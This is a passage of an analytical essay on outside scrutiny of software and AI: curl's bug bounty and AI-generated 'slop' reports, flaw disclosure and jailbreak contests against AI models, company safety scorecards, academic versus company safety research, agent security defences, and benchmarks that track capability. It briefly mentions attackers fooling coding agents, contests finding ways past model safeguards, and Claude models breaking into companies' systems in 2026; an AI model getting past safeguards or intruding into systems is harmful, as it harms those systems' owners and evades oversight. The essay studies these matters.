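Agents are then drawn at random from the pool, which has unlimited copies of each type. Hong and Page concluded that, with probability one, for some N and some smaller N₁, a random group of N₁ agents does better than the N₁ individually best agents out of N.

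Suppose four solutions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. Agent A can turn a 0 or a 1 into a 3 but can't improve a 2. Agent B can turn a 2 into a 3 but can't improve a 0 or a 1. Averaged over the four starting points, A scores 2.75 and B scores 1.75. But two copies of A still can't improve a 2, while A and B together reach 3 from any starting point.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in her 2014 paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She pointed out that the original statement was false unless, roughly, no two solutions have the same value. Adding this condition is easy, but her more serious objection was that the repaired theorem is trivial. When N is large enough, the group of "best" agents consists entirely of copies of one agent, and the second assumption is that this agent sometimes fails. A large enough random group contains every type of agent, and the third assumption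 is that such a group never gets stuck. Thompson also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness more than diversity.

Thompson's objection seems right about real teams. The theorem shows that ability alone isn't always enough, but a company hiring its ten best testers would not hire ten copies of the same person. The model also fits contests badly, because its agents build on each other's work towards a single best answer, while contestants look for many separate flaws and have a reason to hide their methods from rivals.

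In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (2017), Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs them for other organisations. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same software falls too quickly with each one found for reasonable increases in the reward to make up for it. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. Organisations benefit from attracting new researchers, whose different skills let them find flaws that earlier ones couldn't.

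This is stronger evidence for broad participation than the theorem, because it describes what real testers did. But it also implies that each person can expect to earn less as the crowd grows, because new participants compete with existing ones for a shrinking supply of flaws. And Maillart and colleagues studied ordinary software, in which a repaired flaw usually stays repaired.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

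More participants also mean more reports to read. The clearest evidence of this burden comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and is maintained by a small team. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else.

curl opened its bounty in April 2019. Over almost seven years, outsiders found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned more than $100,000, which is cheap for software this widespread. For most of that time, more than 15 percent of reports turned out to describe a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. The team had once read fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability, and now it read more than 20.

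Stenberg blamed this largely on "AI slop", plausible but worthless reports generated with language models. Reports that looked more human had also got worse, perhaps because AI had misled their authors too. Disproving a false report can take a long time, and Stenberg said the work took a serious mental toll. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to make them up, and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

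But in a talk around that time, Stenberg also said that AI tools sometimes catch flaws that other tools have missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

GitHub's system suited the project badly, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that the slop had stopped. daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), says that the number of reports had doubled again, the confirmed share was back to about 15 or 16 percent, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Many of the other reports were useful too. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg put the share describing an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability at about 43 percent.

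Better AI tools are a more natural explanation for the improvement than the end of the payments, though that may have played a part. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in a poll by Stenberg, and they are unlikely to have all just cancelled a bounty. Payments can't fully explain the earlier slop either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had seen no meaningful increase in volume.

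The good reports were a burden too. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The project expected to publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 over the whole bounty program. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 fixes for the October release, including one for a flaw serious enough that the release was moved earlier.

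Curl received more discoveries after it stopped paying for them, and its main shortage became people to fix flaws rather than people to find them. This weakens the idea that more participation is always better. If a team can handle ten good reports a week and receives twenty, the backlog grows, and anyone with similar AI tools may also find the unrepaired flaws. Stenberg has asked the companies that rely on curl to help pay for more developers, but he has little hope that they will.

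Contests that test AI models face the same bottleneck in reviewing submissions. The organisers of the Howard University trial needed about one grader for every five participants. IMDA is looking for ways to automate testing because human red teaming and annotation take so many resources. Gray Swan could handle 1.8 million attempts only because AI did most of the judging. Frontier developers can afford far more staff than curl can, so the cost of review is a weaker excuse for them.

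### Reporting flaws in AI models

Somebody who finds a flaw in a program like curl knows where to send it. For AI models, the route is less clear, particularly if the flaw is a harmful answer and not a security hole. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which borrows from the way software companies coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. It has three parts:

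- Researchers would file standard reports that state which system and version they tested, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might affect. They would also follow agreed rules about how to test.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules.
- A coordination centre would pass each report to all the developers and other organisations that the flaw affects.

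The standard report would make it easier to sort good findings from bad ones, though curl's experience suggests that people can use AI to fill in a form convincingly. The case for the coordination centre is the strongest, because attacks on one company's model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on others. Without a shared channel, a researcher has to contact each company separately or hope that they all notice.

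Developers have adopted parts of this. In 2024 Anthropic began offering rewards to researchers, invited through HackerOne, for finding ways past its safeguards that work across many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered approved applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement $25,000 for a similar finding about biological and chemical risks. Both companies limited their programmes to a few severe dangers and chose the participants, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted a wide scope and open entry. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excluded harmful content, which Google told users to report through the product's feedback button. None of the three programmes would have paid for the stereotypes found in Singapore.

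It is also unknown what share of the flaws found in public contests developers have fixed. The DEF CON, Singapore and Gray Swan contests produced thousands of accepted findings but no public count of repairs. For curl, Stenberg writes that "Every reported problem implies a fixed issue", and anyone can check this because the project publishes its code and advisories.

Part of the difference is technical. A programmer can often remove a software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code and then test that it is gone, but developers can't fix a model this way, and training it on a contest's exact prompts may not stop reworded ones. Gray Swan plans to keep its collection of attacks on a private leaderboard and refresh it through further contests, partly so that developers can't train their models on the test. If it publishes scores for successive models on attacks their developers haven't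 seen, outsiders will be able to tell whether the safeguards improved, though not whether the contests were the reason.

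## Public scorecards of AI companies

People who publish scorecards rate AI companies against a list of criteria and publish a ranking that names each company, whereas the organisers of the DEF CON contest kept secret which company had made each chatbot. They need no special access, because they work mostly from public documents and whatever the companies agree to tell them.

University researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. All three scorecards deal mainly with what companies publish and promise. There is much less evidence on whether a better score makes anyone safer.

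### How a score could change a company

Scorers hope that people with some power over a company will read the ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which contains SaferAI's ratings, describes several ways this could work. A company with a bad reputation may find it harder to hire good people or get on with regulators. Investors can use the ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a model can see what liabilities they might inherit. Campaigners can quote the results. Once one company adopts a practice, its rivals can't easily tell lawmakers that it is impossible.

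Journalists use the grades. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible.

There is also some evidence that AI companies are more transparent when their customers are businesses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A plausible reason is that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so has reason to ask how the developer made it. But the group is small, and one of the four, Amazon, scored slightly below the average for all the companies.

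Naming companies seems to have worked in the face analysis audits, which measured error rates that a company could lower only by changing its software. But a company can often improve its place on a scorecard by changing a document.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began scoring the companies that make foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. The stated aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is to encourage developers to share more information about how they build and deploy their models.

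The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the third and latest edition, published in December 2025, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. For example, a company can earn a point by disclosing which outside groups tested the model before release.

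For this edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4 percent of the time, compared with a bit over half the time if they had guessed at random.

Next, each company saw its scores and could dispute them. Many exchanged long emails or held meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average score. This process corrects real mistakes, but it also favours companies that can spare staff for it.

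These are the scores for the main companies. A dash means that the team did not score the company that year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
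| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

### Why the average rose and then fell

The team used the same indicators in the first two editions but gathered the information differently. In 2023 it searched public documents and probably missed some relevant information. In 2024 it asked companies to file reports, so it no longer missed information that was already public. When the team tested an AI agent on the 2023 kind of search in 2025, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

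But much of the rise in 2024 was real. Companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, in reports that the index's team had requested. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, along with other interventions, improves transparency. That looks right for 2024, since it's hard to see why else the companies would have published those particular facts then.

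The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the index. Of its indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Most of the scoring changes made points harder to earn. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, however general, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. One change made points easier to earn by giving credit to a company that discloses it lacks some information and names the business that holds it.

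The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 21 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 for the whole index, so around two-thirds of the headline decline came from scoring different companies. Seven of those nine lost an average of about 14 points, but large gains by IBM (31 points) and Writer, which sells AI to businesses (16 points), kept the group's average decline small.

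The clearest sign of decline is the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report, which fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This figure doesn't depend on the indicators.

Scores at most of the large developers rose briefly and then fell, while a few companies made lasting gains. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Amazon also gained 27 points over that time, but Fortune (2023) noted that the Amazon model in the first edition had not yet been generally released, which may explain its very low starting score.

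### Meta's lost points

Meta had the highest score in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025 its score fell by 29 points: eight on the resources used to build the model, 13 on the model itself and eight on its use.

Some of these losses are easy to trace. The team scored Meta's Llama 2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of content it wanted the model to avoid, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice. It published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4. Meta had also disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

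The stricter indicators probably explain only a small part of Meta's fall. Amazon and Google faced the same new questions and, like Meta, wrote their own reports in both years, yet Amazon lost only two points and Google six. The new questions might have suited Meta less well than the other two companies. But by not releasing a technical report, Meta clearly told the public less than it used to.

None of this shows that Llama 4 was more dangerous than Llama 2.

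### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety practices more broadly, and it has published four editions of its index since late 2024. The newest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. It uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing catastrophes such as losing control of AI), governance, and information sharing. The institute collects public evidence and surveys each company. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in each area, and the institute averages their grades.

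For SaferAI's narrower ratings, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18 percent, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

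The three scorecards compare as follows:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 14 | F | 16% |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | no framework |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | no framework |
| Mistral | 18 | F | no framework |

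The scorecards agree about which companies rank highest but mostly disagree about those in the middle. DeepSeek and Meta disclose about the same amount, but DeepSeek fails the AI Safety Index and Meta doesn't. SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

Meta's grades also show that transparency and safety practices can move in opposite directions. Meta failed the first AI Safety Index, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025 its grade had risen to a D, but its transparency score had roughly halved over about the same period.

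The safety grades are also hard to compare. The first edition covered six companies, and an earlier version had 33 indicators. SaferAI's rating of Anthropic is out of date because it applies to a May 2025 policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

The companies' record on their promises is more informative than their grades. According to the July 2026 edition, the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Regular grading did not stop the companies from retreating, although they might have retreated further without it.

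### A higher score without more safety

The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice, such as giving an internal body the power to halt a release, would take real work to follow. But the institute also tells several companies to publish information, including a whistleblower policy.

The transparency index also gives developers a point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy. If a company has had such a policy on its internal website for years and now posts it publicly, its score rises from, say, 40 to 41, but an engineer who wants to report a dangerous model has the same protection as before. Publication may help a little later, because outsiders can point out when the company breaks its own rules, but the company gets the point whether or not it follows the policy.

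This is a realistic worry. The institute's reviewers thought that Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Anyone who scored only the document would have missed this.

The transparency index measures public access to information, but safety depends on what the system and the company do. IBM earned 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, for a version of Granite. It told the index team that an 8-billion-parameter model in the Granite 3 series had cost about $10 million to build. A small, cheap model like this poses few of the dangers that most worry people about frontier models, so IBM's near-perfect score is little evidence of how to make those models safe.

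A company can also become safer without becoming more transparent. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly involve private disclosure. If a developer privately tells a regulator about a flaw and then repairs it, users are better off, but the developer's score does not rise on a scorecard based on public documents.

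Testing the models avoids some of these problems. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. A company can't raise its score by publishing policies, though it might by training its model on similar questions. The index also covers only a small part of safety. It doesn't measure whether a company would delay releasing a dangerous model or how well the company protects its model weights from theft.

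### Weights, positions and replies

Any scorecard involves a judgment about what matters most, even one like the transparency index that counts each indicator equally. A company gains three points there for publishing the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of its training, but only one for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results on time.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more openly on judgement. Its reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much one harsh or generous reviewer changed the result. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic's grades ranged from D+ on existential safety to B+ on information sharing, and its overall grade could be anything in between, depending on the weights. Its first place depends less on the weights because it led in five of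 the six areas.

SaferAI answers this objection best. It published its weights, along with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can find the exact entry they dispute.

Another objection is that the scorers have positions of their own. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* appears on a site that also announces a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which the institute launched in early 2026. Bad grades for the industry help that campaign. The index also lowers Mistral's grade partly because its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, and someone who agreed with them would say that the institute was grading an opinion.

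Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". An outside panel, not the institute, grades the companies, but some of its members, like the institute, campaign for regulation. So it seems sensible to trust the facts in the index more than the letter grades, because anyone can check, for example, whether a pledge got weaker by comparing two versions of it.

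The other scorers have smaller conflicts, which they disclose. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of 12. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team finalised the scores.

The most serious objection is still that scorers reward paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) notes that Anthropic came top while facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, but the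 company still ranked first.

Stelling and colleagues concede much of this. They check whether a company promises certain processes, not whether the processes are any good. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high, or hire auditors who aren't independent, and still score well. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the public safety documentation it had committed to. They argue that a low score is still informative, because a framework that leaves out basic safeguards probably describes inadequate risk management.

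That is a fair defence of low scores, though they admit that a careful company might write little down. It gives less reason to trust high scores.

### From scores to laws

Scorecards might matter most by informing legislation. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI need to know what companies already disclose and what they could reasonably be required to disclose, and a list of 100 precise indicators gives them a starting point. If IBM can report how much energy it used to train a model, a rival will struggle to argue that reporting it is impossible.

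Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the 2023 index for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and for the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is the most direct example of the index's influence, but the claim comes from the index's own team, and the EU's negotiations were well advanced when the first edition appeared. The influence of individuals is easier to document. Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the index, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

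Policymakers also see these findings in summaries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey of the field, repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

Laws also influence scorecards. The team wrote its 2025 training-data indicators to match a template from the EU's AI Office, and Google added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework, in line with the EU's code.

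California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Regulators could use ratings like SaferAI's to find promises specific enough to enforce. But the law may also discourage the firm commitments that SaferAI rewards, because a company's lawyers may prefer vague ones that are hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises create legal exposure and argue that this is the point of making them.

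The EU's law may soon do more for transparency than any ranking has. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject companies have been most secretive about in every edition of the transparency index. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to penalize developers that don't comply. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise as a result, and if they do, the law will deserve most of the credit.

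## What university and company researchers study

Scorecards compare AI companies with one another. Comparing the companies' published research with that of outsiders can show whether outsiders ask different questions and use different methods, as supporters of broad participation expect.

### Papers from five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

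Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team split the credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the universities had 438 safety papers and the companies had 255. Safety papers made up a slightly larger share of the companies' work on generative AI (about a sixth) than of the universities' (about an eighth).

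A language model then sorted the safety papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), interpretability and transparency, ethics and bias, privacy and security, agents, policy and governance, and risks after release. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models not yet in use. Ethics and bias, which Buolamwini and Gebru studied in face analysis, was far more prominent in the universities' work.

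Strauss and colleagues also searched every title and abstract for words connected with risky uses of AI. The table gives the number of papers they found, after splitting the credit, and the share of each group's output on generative AI:

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
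| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The universities devoted well over twice as large a share of their research to medicine and misinformation as the companies did. The companies devoted twice as large a share as the universities to accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, problems that annoy paying customers. The two groups' priorities therefore differ somewhat, roughly as one would expect from their incentives.

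But these subjects together made up only about 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues plausibly suggest that the companies, which hold the records of how people use their products, could help someone sue them by publishing what the records show. University researchers, who have less to lose by publishing, don't have the records.

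These counts are rough. A keyword search finds papers about a subject whether or not they concern safety. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers counted as safety research. The team left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, so it missed some of the companies' testing. It also left out charities and independent groups, so the paper on emergent misalignment would count only for its authors at the six universities.

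Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think has drawn companies towards speculative dangers. This argument is weaker now, because research on how models might misbehave has looked much less speculative since Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. The neglect of present harms is still a problem, but companies could study both.

### What citations leave out

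Other researchers cite company papers far more often than university papers. The companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most prolific universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Choice of topic doesn't explain the gap, because company papers were still much more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent when Strauss and colleagues compared papers on the same topics.

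A citation shows that another author mentioned the paper, not that a developer changed anything or that fewer people came to harm. Authors cite papers they think are wrong, papers whose model they used, and papers that everyone else in the field cites. Thiel's report got LAION-5B withdrawn, for example, but no one could learn that from its citation count.

Citation totals also depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters. It seems fair to conclude that company researchers have more influence over what other researchers work on, but not that their work improves safety more.

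### Disciplines and methods

University researchers don't necessarily use different methods from company researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 percent of them academics, and interviewed 17. The questions covered research with human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork, which can show how AI affects its users.

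Every group wanted more of this research than it was doing. But technical researchers valued it less than social scientists of technology did, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. One doctoral student said they had to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the work look like ordinary AI research, because their adviser cared about benchmark scores. A university computer scientist with these priorities may have more in common with an engineer at OpenAI than with a sociologist at the same university.

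Cost is another reason to choose computational research over studies of people. One interviewee gave up a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Universities do have one advantage in studying people: they have ethics boards to review the experiments. Interviewees said that companies and non-profits often lack such boards.

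The sample came mainly from one conference, and people who agreed to an interview probably already liked this kind of research. Still, the survey suggests that anyone who wants diverse methods should choose people from different disciplines, as the organisers of the Singapore contest did, not just from different employers.

### Defences that no product uses

Outside research can be original and still have no effect, if nobody adopts it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 59 academic papers on the security of AI agents with 21 agent products, including Claude Code and Cursor, as of April 2026. They sorted the defences that involve a user's intentions into five kinds:

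| Defence | Papers | Products using it |
|---|---|---|
| The user limits which files or services the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| The user approves individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Labels mark which data the agent can trust | 8 | 0 |
| An AI model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

In Wang, Li and Tian's table, the defence academics study most is written rules, which two thirds of the products use. This contradicts their statement that academics most study the two unused defences. But the rules in the papers tend to differ from those in the products. Academics have designed formal languages for rules that a computer can enforce exactly, but most users couldn't write in them. The products let people write instructions in plain English, which the agent then interprets, so an attacker who fools the agent may also get around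 the rules.

Wang, Li and Tian take the companies' choices as evidence that human control works better. They have some good arguments for human control. A request like "fix this bug" is too vague for a second model to judge every action against, and an attacker who can trick the first model may be able to trick the second.

However, approval buttons are also easy to build, and they shift responsibility to the user. One coding task can produce dozens of requests for approval. The paper compares these to browser security warnings, which people dismiss more than 90 percent of the time without reading. So when companies ignore an academic defence, that is weak evidence that it doesn't work, but much better evidence that it isn't yet protecting anyone.

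### Safety tests that measure general ability

Researchers may improve a safety score without making AI safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general ability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning:

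cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's result on the first test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, and −1 means that it is reversed. These are some of the results, where a higher safety score always means safer:

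| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on hard tasks | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

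For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks track general ability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests track each other. More capable models did worse on the last three, so developers couldn't expect to fix those problems just by scaling up.

The formula used to score a model's stated confidence can determine whether the score mainly reflects accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, and another is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent. Both describe their own reliability perfectly. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model scores better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found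 that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that isolates how well confidence matches reliability.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If better models do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But a university team that raises a TruthfulQA score may have found an improvement that the next, larger model would have brought anyway, in which case the team's work adds little. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good.

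Greater ability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of BBQ, the bias benchmark that the Singapore organisers started from, agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned in 2024 that developers were misusing part of BBQ as a safety measure. Many companies did not change how they measured bias after this warning from outside researchers, and two years later Desai and colleagues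 found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported with a new model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and grades it by F1, the measure that CCDH's image classifier was also graded by. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

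F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Wang, Han and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about correlations in general. They found a strong trade-off between two safety measures across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but almost no correlation across 18 models (0.02). With 26 models, Ren and colleagues' largest correlations are unlikely to vanish, but the moderate ones could change a lot.

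All five members of this team describe themselves as independent researchers, and they needed only ordinary API access. Outsiders can therefore do a good job of checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and companies have little reason to check tests that make them look good.

### Computing power and pay

Other kinds of research need more computing than universities can afford. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a frontier model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Less than a decade earlier, a university could train a language model on a handful of chips. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion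 on DeepMind, as much as the US government spent on all non-defence academic research into AI.

The gap now affects how fast people can work as well as what they can train. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. These researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. An equally talented academic who worked the same hours with public models would fall behind.

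The pay gap makes it unsurprising that researchers leave universities for AI companies. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Frazier and Chandar, who stayed at the University of Texas and Stanford, write that friends and colleagues at both have gone to AI companies, and worry that society will lose the expertise to govern what those companies build. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* advises universities not to try to match the pay. They would probably fail, and trying would take money from junior researchers.

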